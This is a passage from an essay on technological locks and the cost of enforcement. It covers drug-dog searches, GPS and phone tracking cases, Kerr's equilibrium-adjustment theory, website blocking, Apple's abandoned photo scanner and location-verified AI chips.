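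Requiring that a lock block no lawful use might still protect tinkering. A lock that resists removal usually rejects any software that the manufacturer has not signed, so an owner who only wants to fix a fault or add a feature may be unable to. Legislators could ban such changes, and the lock would again block nothing lawful, but only because they had changed what counts as lawful. Rich makes a similar criticism of laws that make evading a lock a crime in itself, because these laws no longer rest on the harm that justified the lock. A lock on a programmable device can therefore be both perfect and hard to remove only if someone approves every harmless change that an owner might want.

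### Searches that reveal only contraband

For more than forty years, American courts have dealt with something much like the perfect lock, a search that reveals only whether someone has something illegal. Lawyers call this a binary search, because the answer is yes or no. Lessig's worm was an imaginary example, and the usual real one is a dog trained to smell drugs.

*Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) was a Supreme Court case about a driver whom police had stopped for speeding. While one officer wrote a warning, another walked a drug-detection dog around the car, though the police had no specific reason to suspect drugs. The dog alerted at the trunk, the officers found marijuana, and a court sentenced the driver to 12 years in prison and a fine of $256,136.

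Six justices sided with the police. The New York Times explained that the ruling suggested the sniff was not a search, since it could not invade a law-abiding person's privacy. The Washington Times (2005) quotes Justice Stevens, who reasoned for the majority that nobody has a legitimate interest in possessing contraband, so a method that reveals nothing else "compromises no legitimate privacy interest". Four years earlier, the Court had ruled against police who used a heat detector on a house without a warrant. The majority saw no conflict between the rulings, because heat can also reveal lawful activities inside a home.

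Justice Souter dissented, calling the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction" and citing tests in which dogs gave false alerts between 12.5 and 60 per cent of the time. When a dog is wrong, officers may search an innocent person's belongings, but this objection would not apply to a dog that was never wrong. Justice Ginsburg objected that bringing a drug dog to a routine traffic stop makes the encounter more hostile, which would be true however accurate the dog was.

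In *Binary Searches and the Central Meaning of the Fourth Amendment*, Lawrence Rosenthal (2014) uses binary searches to separate two views of what makes a search unreasonable. On the pragmatic view, courts should balance what police gain against what people lose. A binary search is unlikely to harm the innocent, so police could reasonably use it on anyone, even without suspicion. On the libertarian view, the Constitution limits how far the government may look into private life. An unlimited power to run binary searches would exceed that limit even if it never exposed anything innocent.

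The Court has not followed either view consistently. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), five of the nine justices held that police conducted a search by bringing a drug dog to the front door of a house. Lawrence Rosenthal considers this an incomplete victory for the libertarian view. The ruling relied on the officers' physical intrusion, so police could avoid it by using a sensor that works from the street. As long as the government may ban an item even in someone's home, it is hard to say what legitimate interest a perfect search for that item would harm. Rosenthal concludes that only the pragmatic view can make sense of the law as technology improves.

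Fallon describes the same law and finds it alarming because a government could detect illegal files on a phone, or contraband in a bedroom drawer, without revealing anything else, and the Fourth Amendment would offer no protection. Better procedures would not help, because the search is already flawless, so Fallon wants the Constitution to protect some lawbreaking directly. The argument supplies the interest that seemed to be missing, but it relies on a benefit, the development of law and morals, and does not show that the government has no right to look.

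A lock is milder than a drug dog because it gives the government no information and sends nobody to prison. But the lock stays in the device permanently, while the dog leaves after a few minutes. Someone who thinks the government has no business bringing a drug dog to the front door would probably object more to one kept inside the house, even if it never signaled that it had found drugs.

### Principles, or costs that nobody counted?

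Some of the remaining objections are about consequences. Losing test cases, weakening people's habit of judging for themselves and pushing a few drunk drivers towards other drugs would each harm society, and researchers could in principle measure these harms without asking who objects. They are therefore costs in the sense that makes the cost-tracking claim testable, and even the "perfect" lock has them. If lawsuits, public notices and continued policing reduced these costs, the objections should weaken, as the claim predicts.

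The value of choosing and the insult to owners are harder to classify. They seem hard to measure except by asking people whether they felt wronged. Rich nevertheless lists autonomy (people's interest in making decisions and acting on them) as a cost, and treats whether the state may override that interest as a separate question. Burk and Gillespie present respect for autonomy as an alternative to adding up social costs and benefits. The dispute is partly about definitions, because two people could agree on every fact about a lock, and on how bad its remaining drawback was, and still disagree about whether to call that drawback a cost.

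Asking about trade-offs avoids some of this. Suppose a perfect school lock would save one life a year, then ten, then a thousand. Objectors who would accept the lock at some number are weighing their objection against the benefit, whatever they call it. If no number would be enough, the objection is a side constraint. Pruss explicitly allows weighty reasons to override the presumption against locked tools, and Rich would accept an alcohol sensor that stopped a few lawful drivers. Mendlow's right of mental integrity is a better candidate for a side constraint, but it would rule out a compulsory drug, not a lock.

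Most of these objections can therefore be outweighed by a large enough benefit, but they don't depend on how much the lock costs or how often it fails. An owner who would accept the insult to save a thousand lives might still reject a lock that saved one, even if it were free and never failed.

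## Is the high cost of restriction itself a protection?

A lock that cost owners nothing would probably cost the government very little to use, and some people would object to it for that reason. When a restriction is expensive to enforce, officials save it for the cases they care about most and leave everyone else alone, even if no law protects them. If this argument is right, some objections will grow as restrictions get cheaper, which is the opposite of what the cost-tracking claim implies.

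Both predictions can be right, because they concern different costs. The cost-tracking claim is about burdens on innocent people, while this argument is about what the enforcer spends. Suppose a state has $10 million a year to keep guns out of certain places, and

total burden = number of places × burden per place

With $10 million a year, the state can guard 100 places at $100,000 each. If it can instead add a place to the list in every gun's lock for $100, the same money covers 100,000 places. Even if each listed place burdens lawful owners only a tenth as much as a guarded one, the total burden could be 100 times higher. The state might not list that many places, but the cost of guards would no longer limit the number.

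### Protection by inconvenience

*Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) calls barriers of this kind "latent structural constraints". They are side effects of the technology of the time, which makes some activities too much trouble to do on a large scale, and nobody designs them as safeguards.

Surden gives the example of social security numbers and bank details in court files. The files were public, but anyone who wanted a particular number had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through thousands of pages. That effort protected the information until courts put searchable copies online, which removed the protection without anyone repealing a law.

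A practical barrier that protects privacy can vanish without people noticing, as they would if legislators repealed a privacy law, because lawmakers never needed to write the protection down. For the same reason, the lack of a law doesn't show that society decided to leave the information unprotected. Surden wants policymakers to look for these hidden protections before a cheap technology spreads, and to decide whether a law should replace them. *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, a 2026 conference paper, similarly argues that a country abdicates the choice of how much privacy its citizens have from the state when it lets that privacy drift by default.

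A law can also be more precise than the barrier it replaces. For example, paper files hindered both historians and identity thieves, but a law could stop only the thieves.

Device locks are also structural constraints, but they constrain the owner. Surden imagines a car whose computer prevents it from going faster than 100 miles an hour. Installing that limiter also removes a constraint on the government, which no longer has to pay officers to catch the driver exceeding that speed.

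### The price of following someone

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), federal agents had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". He gave no figures, but *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014), written in response to the case, puts prices on one of these practical protections.

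Bankston and Soltani estimated that an FBI agent costs $50 an hour. Following a car secretly takes about five agents in five cars that each cost $5 an hour to run, for a total of $275 an hour. With GPS, two agents spend an hour attaching the device and an hour removing it, which costs $200, and the tracking service adds $40 a month. The last column below divides $1 million by the cost of tracking one person for 28 days.

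| Method | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days | People tracked for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $275 | $184,800 | 5 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 | 14 |
| GPS device | $0.36 | $240 | 4,166 |
| Phone tracking through the cheapest carrier | $0.04 | $30 | 33,333 |

They propose a rule of thumb for courts: a new technique violates people's expectations of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. The rule fits the cases they consider. Beepers cut the cost of secretly following a car by a little more than half, and in 1983 the Supreme Court let police use one on public roads without a warrant. GPS was nearly 300 times cheaper than a beeper, and five justices in *Jones* thought that long-term GPS tracking invaded privacy.

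Bankston and Soltani admit that the tenfold threshold is somewhat arbitrary. It could also miss gradual change. If three successive inventions each made tracking five times cheaper, tracking would become 125 times cheaper overall, but no single invention would cross the threshold. The cost figures leave out equipment and the time agents spend studying the results, so they understate the cost of a whole investigation.

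### How courts respond

In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr (2011) argues that American judges have long responded to changes in technology, mostly by intuition. The Supreme Court tightens the rules on searches when technology makes evidence much easier for the police to get, and loosens them when technology helps criminals. For example, cars helped criminals, and police may search a car without the warrant they would need for a house. Kerr compares the judges to drivers who press the accelerator uphill and ease off downhill to keep a steady speed.

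The clearest recent example is the Supreme Court's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). While investigating a series of shop robberies in Michigan and Ohio, the FBI got phone companies' records of which antennas Timothy Carpenter's phone had used. The records covered 127 days and gave 12,898 locations, about 101 a day. Prosecutors had court orders, but these required only reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant, a much lower standard than for a warrant. An agent used the records to place the phone near four of the robberies, and a court sentenced Carpenter to more than 100 years in prison.

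In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that obtaining a person's past location records from a phone company was a search, and that police generally need a warrant for it. Chief Justice Roberts described phone tracking as "remarkably easy, cheap, and efficient". Police once had to choose a suspect before following anyone, but phone companies were keeping location records on all their customers for up to five years. Requiring a warrant restored some of the effort that the technology had removed.

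In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about "geofence" warrants. With these warrants, police draw a circle around a crime scene and require a company to identify phones that were inside it. Google received its first such warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The justices ruled 6–3 that obtaining even a short period of someone's location data is a search, and left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in the case was valid. By then Google had already made such searches harder by changing its system. In July 2025 it moved users' location histories from its own servers, where they were easy to search, to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer these warrants.

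The main criticism of Kerr's theory is that it has no fixed starting point. Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, illustrates this with a case in which police pointed a heat detector at a house. The Court required a warrant, supposedly to preserve the privacy people had when they adopted the Fourth Amendment. But people then heated their homes with fires, and anyone on the road could see the smoke. A judge who took that as the baseline might have allowed the detector, while one who started from a modern house with central heating might not have. Slobogin also points out that Kerr's theory could have fitted either result in *Jones*, which was still undecided. The old balance may not deserve preserving either, since people who have read about police states may worry more about collected data than the colonists did.

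Kerr's reply, *Defending Equilibrium Adjustment* (2012), denies that the theory is a form of originalism, the view that the Constitution keeps its original meaning. Judges can start from the period just before the technology changed, but they must still decide which change counts. That choice matters less when the change is enormous. By Bankston and Soltani's figures, the cheapest phone tracking costs about 2,400 times less than a beeper and 6,200 times less than five cars, so using either the beeper or the cars as the baseline supports tighter rules. Slobogin's criticism is more damaging in closer cases, and the Court's use of the kind of reasoning Kerr suggests doesn't answer it. Kerr now calls the theory the Court's "adopted methodology", according to Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*.

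In *Constitutional Rights and Technological Change*, Han (2020) uses *Carpenter* to ask whether a right preserves a particular balance between citizens and the state or a principle that applies however that balance shifts. Cheap enforcement by itself gives people a reason to demand new protection only if the right preserves a balance.

These rulings would give owners of locked devices limited help. *Carpenter* did not restrict ordinary security cameras, and The Flaw, an online legal magazine, reports that one company's cameras now scan 20 billion vehicles a month in the United States. An article on Lawfare, a site on law and national security, expresses doubt that *Chatrie* will protect much unless legislatures fill the gaps it left. More importantly, the rulings are about collecting evidence, so a gun lock that gave the police no information might not be a search, however cheaply the government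 could extend it. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Equilibrium Adjustment and Second Amendment Doctrine* (2020) considers applying Kerr's theory to gun rights, but the Supreme Court has not adopted the theory in that area.

### Adding another purpose

The first rule in a lock is expensive because someone has to develop the sensor and fit it to millions of devices. They also have to win the political argument. Adding later rules costs almost nothing. McHale's gun lock would download its forbidden zones from a database, so an official could add the site of tomorrow's protest as easily as a new school. Petrie and colleagues suggest that AI chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working. The updates are meant to keep the rules current as new dangers appear, but they could also add rules for purposes that nobody had accepted when the chips went on sale.

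Internet filters have widened in this way. In 2004 the British phone company BT introduced a filter called Cleanfeed to block images of child abuse. In 2011 film studios asked the High Court to make BT use it against Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The judge agreed, partly because the cost was modest. BT had estimated about £5,000 to start and £100 for each later change. Courts later ordered internet providers to block other piracy sites, and then websites selling counterfeit luxury goods.

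Each of those orders may have been reasonable. A judge deciding whether to block one more website weighs a real harm against a cost of £100, and nobody has to decide whether Britain should have a general system for blocking websites. Restrictions don't always keep widening, though. DJI extended its no-fly zones from airports to power plants and wildfires, but later stopped enforcing most of them.

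### Apple's photo scanner

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos for known images of child abuse before uploading them to its iCloud storage service. The phone would compute a short code from each photo and compare it with a list of codes supplied by child-safety groups. Neither Apple nor the owner would learn the result of any single comparison. Apple's staff could look at the matching images only after about 30 matches, and would report the account if they confirmed the matches.

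In 2021, Apple announced a plan to check photos being uploaded to iCloud for known child sexual abuse images. It put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. The check would take no effort from users, and reviewers would almost never see an innocent person's photos. If objections depended only on such costs, they should have been mild, but more than 90 civil-society groups asked Apple to abandon the plan.

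Many of the critics feared that a government might order Apple to add a banned cartoon or a photograph of a protest to the list, since the phone would search for whatever was on it. Apple promised to refuse, but a company that sells phones in a country has to obey its laws or leave. Apple also said it would use only codes that came from at least two organisations under different governments. That would stop one organisation from slipping in an image, but not two governments working together. Within two weeks, researchers had also made two different images that produced the same code, though Apple said that a second check on its servers would catch such tricks.

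Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In a 2023 letter to a child-safety group, Apple's head of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new ways to get in. He also adopted the critics' main argument, that searching for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance".

The episode is evidence against the cost-tracking claim if "cost" means only what the scanner would have done on its first day. If it includes the chance of later misuse, the claim survives:

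expected burden = burden now + (chance of widening × burden if widened)

A more accurate scanner lowers only the first part, and may make widening more likely because governments would find the system more useful. People can reasonably fear a device more because it works, as with smart guns under New Jersey's law.

Dropping the plan had drawbacks for other people. Victims sued Apple in 2024 for failing to look for pictures of their abuse that remain in circulation, and West Virginia's attorney general brought a similar case in February 2026. Apple has kept a different kind of scanner, which blurs nude pictures on children's phones and reports nothing to Apple or the police.

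### Scanning in Europe and Britain

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search for child abuse material. Many services encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, which means the scanning would have to happen on the phone. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exempt those services and to limit orders to people or groups linked to abuse. In November 2025 the member states' governments also dropped compulsory scanning from their negotiating position. They kept voluntary scanning and asked the Commission to review within three years whether to make it compulsory. Neither Parliament nor the governments entered the 2026 negotiations wanting compulsory scanning of everyone's encrypted messages, but the review would give supporters another chance to argue for it.

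Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 already lets the regulator, Ofcom, require companies to use approved technology to find child abuse material in private messages. Ministers said Ofcom would not use this power on encrypted services until it was technically feasible. In December 2025 the government said it wanted to make it impossible for children to take, share or view nude images, and called on technology companies to help. An amendment that Lord Nash proposed to a bill on children and schools would have gone further by requiring phones and tablets to have tamper-proof software that prevents people from recording, sending or viewing child abuse material.

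Software that blocks a picture without reporting it is a use-based restriction, and it avoids the worst result of a mistaken report, a police investigation. But it can't rely on a list of known images, because a new photograph won't be on the list. It has to classify what the picture shows, so it could block a parent's photo of a baby's rash. Extending the restriction would mean training the software to recognise other content. A version that restricted only children would also need to identify them, so adults might have to prove their age to use their own cameras freely.

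### Who holds the switch?

Location-limited chips give someone more direct power than a scanner would. Whoever runs the landmark server can disable a chip just by not answering it.

Suppose an American company runs the landmark server in Singapore that 100,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre use to verify their location. During a trade dispute, Washington orders the company to stop answering requests from Malaysia. After the next failed check, the chips slow down or stop, and their owner loses about $2 million a day. The order costs Washington almost nothing, and it turns a location rule into a way to punish the owner over the trade dispute, even though the chips have not moved.

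Owners might object even if nobody ever gave such an order. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree when someone else can interfere with them at will, as a slave is even under a kind master. On this view, owners are already less free if their data centres depend on the goodwill of a landmark's operator. Cheaper or more accurate checks would not answer this objection, but limits on the operator's power might.

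Chips that send anonymous requests are harder to single out, but the operator could still refuse everyone, and a request's network address often shows which country or company it came from. Sending requests through a relay would hide the address, but the added delay would make the location check less precise. A relay that added 5 milliseconds to the round trip would make the chip appear up to 500 km farther away.

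**Several independent landmarks.** A chip near Kuala Lumpur could use servers in Malaysia, Singapore and the Indonesian island of Sumatra, each under a different government. How much this helps depends on how many must answer. Suppose each server has a 1 per cent chance of refusing an honest chip and a 1 per cent chance of being under a smuggler's control:

| Replies the chip needs | Honest chip blocked | Smuggled chip accepted |
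|---|---|---|
| One, from a single server | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 3% | 0.0001% |

Requiring replies from two of three servers greatly reduces both risks, but only if the servers fail independently. If the companies running them all obey the same government, three servers are little better than one.

A fixed list of rules would restore some of the old cost of widening a restriction. The 2000 gun patent includes a memory that the owner can't change. If nobody else could change it either, a government that wanted to add a forbidden place would have to wait for people to buy new guns. But existing guns would also keep locking at schools that had closed, and no one could correct mistakes in the list. A compromise would let updates remove restrictions but not add them. This would suit guns better than AI chips, since Petrie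 and colleagues expect the dangers from AI to change too quickly for a fixed list.

A law can expire unless legislators renew it, and a device can drop a restriction after a certain date. The device would need a clock that its owner couldn't set forward. Renewal can also become routine. Congress set several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire in 2005, then repeatedly extended some of them. Still, the expiry dates gave opponents regular chances to make their case, and they eventually succeeded when the last of these powers lapsed in 2020.

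The law could require a judge to approve each new forbidden place or use, as judges approve warrants. The Cleanfeed case shows that this remedy is weak when judges consider one addition at a time, so the law would also need to limit what they may approve. Courts are also slow. The ruling in *Chatrie* came ten years after Google received its first geofence warrant. Kerr thinks some delay is good, because judges who rule early may misunderstand a technology that is still changing. But a data centre whose chips had stopped could not wait years, so it would need a court that could order whoever runs the servers to make them answer within days.

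For chips, the best combination is probably requiring replies from two of three servers under different governments and allowing a fast appeal to a court. Guns and cars don't need landmark servers, so a fixed list that only a new law can extend would protect their owners better.

### Whom does expensive enforcement protect?

Expensive enforcement protects guilty people along with innocent ones, because it stops useful searches as well as abusive ones. Nobody would propose making fingerprints harder to read so that the police would use them less. In the *Chatrie* case, cheap location data helped police find the man who had robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000, after witnesses and cameras had failed to identify him.

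High cost also protects some innocent people much better than others. Police who can afford to stop only a few people have to choose them, and the young man Lessig saw held against a wall said that they chose him all the time. High cost protects people the government finds uninteresting, who need protection least, but it does not deter a government from watching the people it most wants to watch. The FBI wiretapped Martin Luther King Jr. despite the expense, and in 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, one for every 180 people in the country.

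This reply is a strong argument against deliberately keeping enforcement expensive, but a weaker one for installing locks without new legal limits. A lock that applies to everyone equally can still enforce a rule aimed at one group, such as a restriction covering only one neighbourhood. Cheap enforcement would also have made it easier for the FBI to extend its surveillance of King to everyone who marched with him.

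Universal restrictions have a safeguard that selective ones lack, because universal restrictions annoy people with political influence. The seat-belt interlock inconvenienced nearly every buyer of a new car, and Congress banned the requirement within about a year. But this safeguard works only if the restriction is a nuisance. If a lock almost never bothered lawful users, few people would write to Congress about it, and the public might not notice when the government added a new rule.
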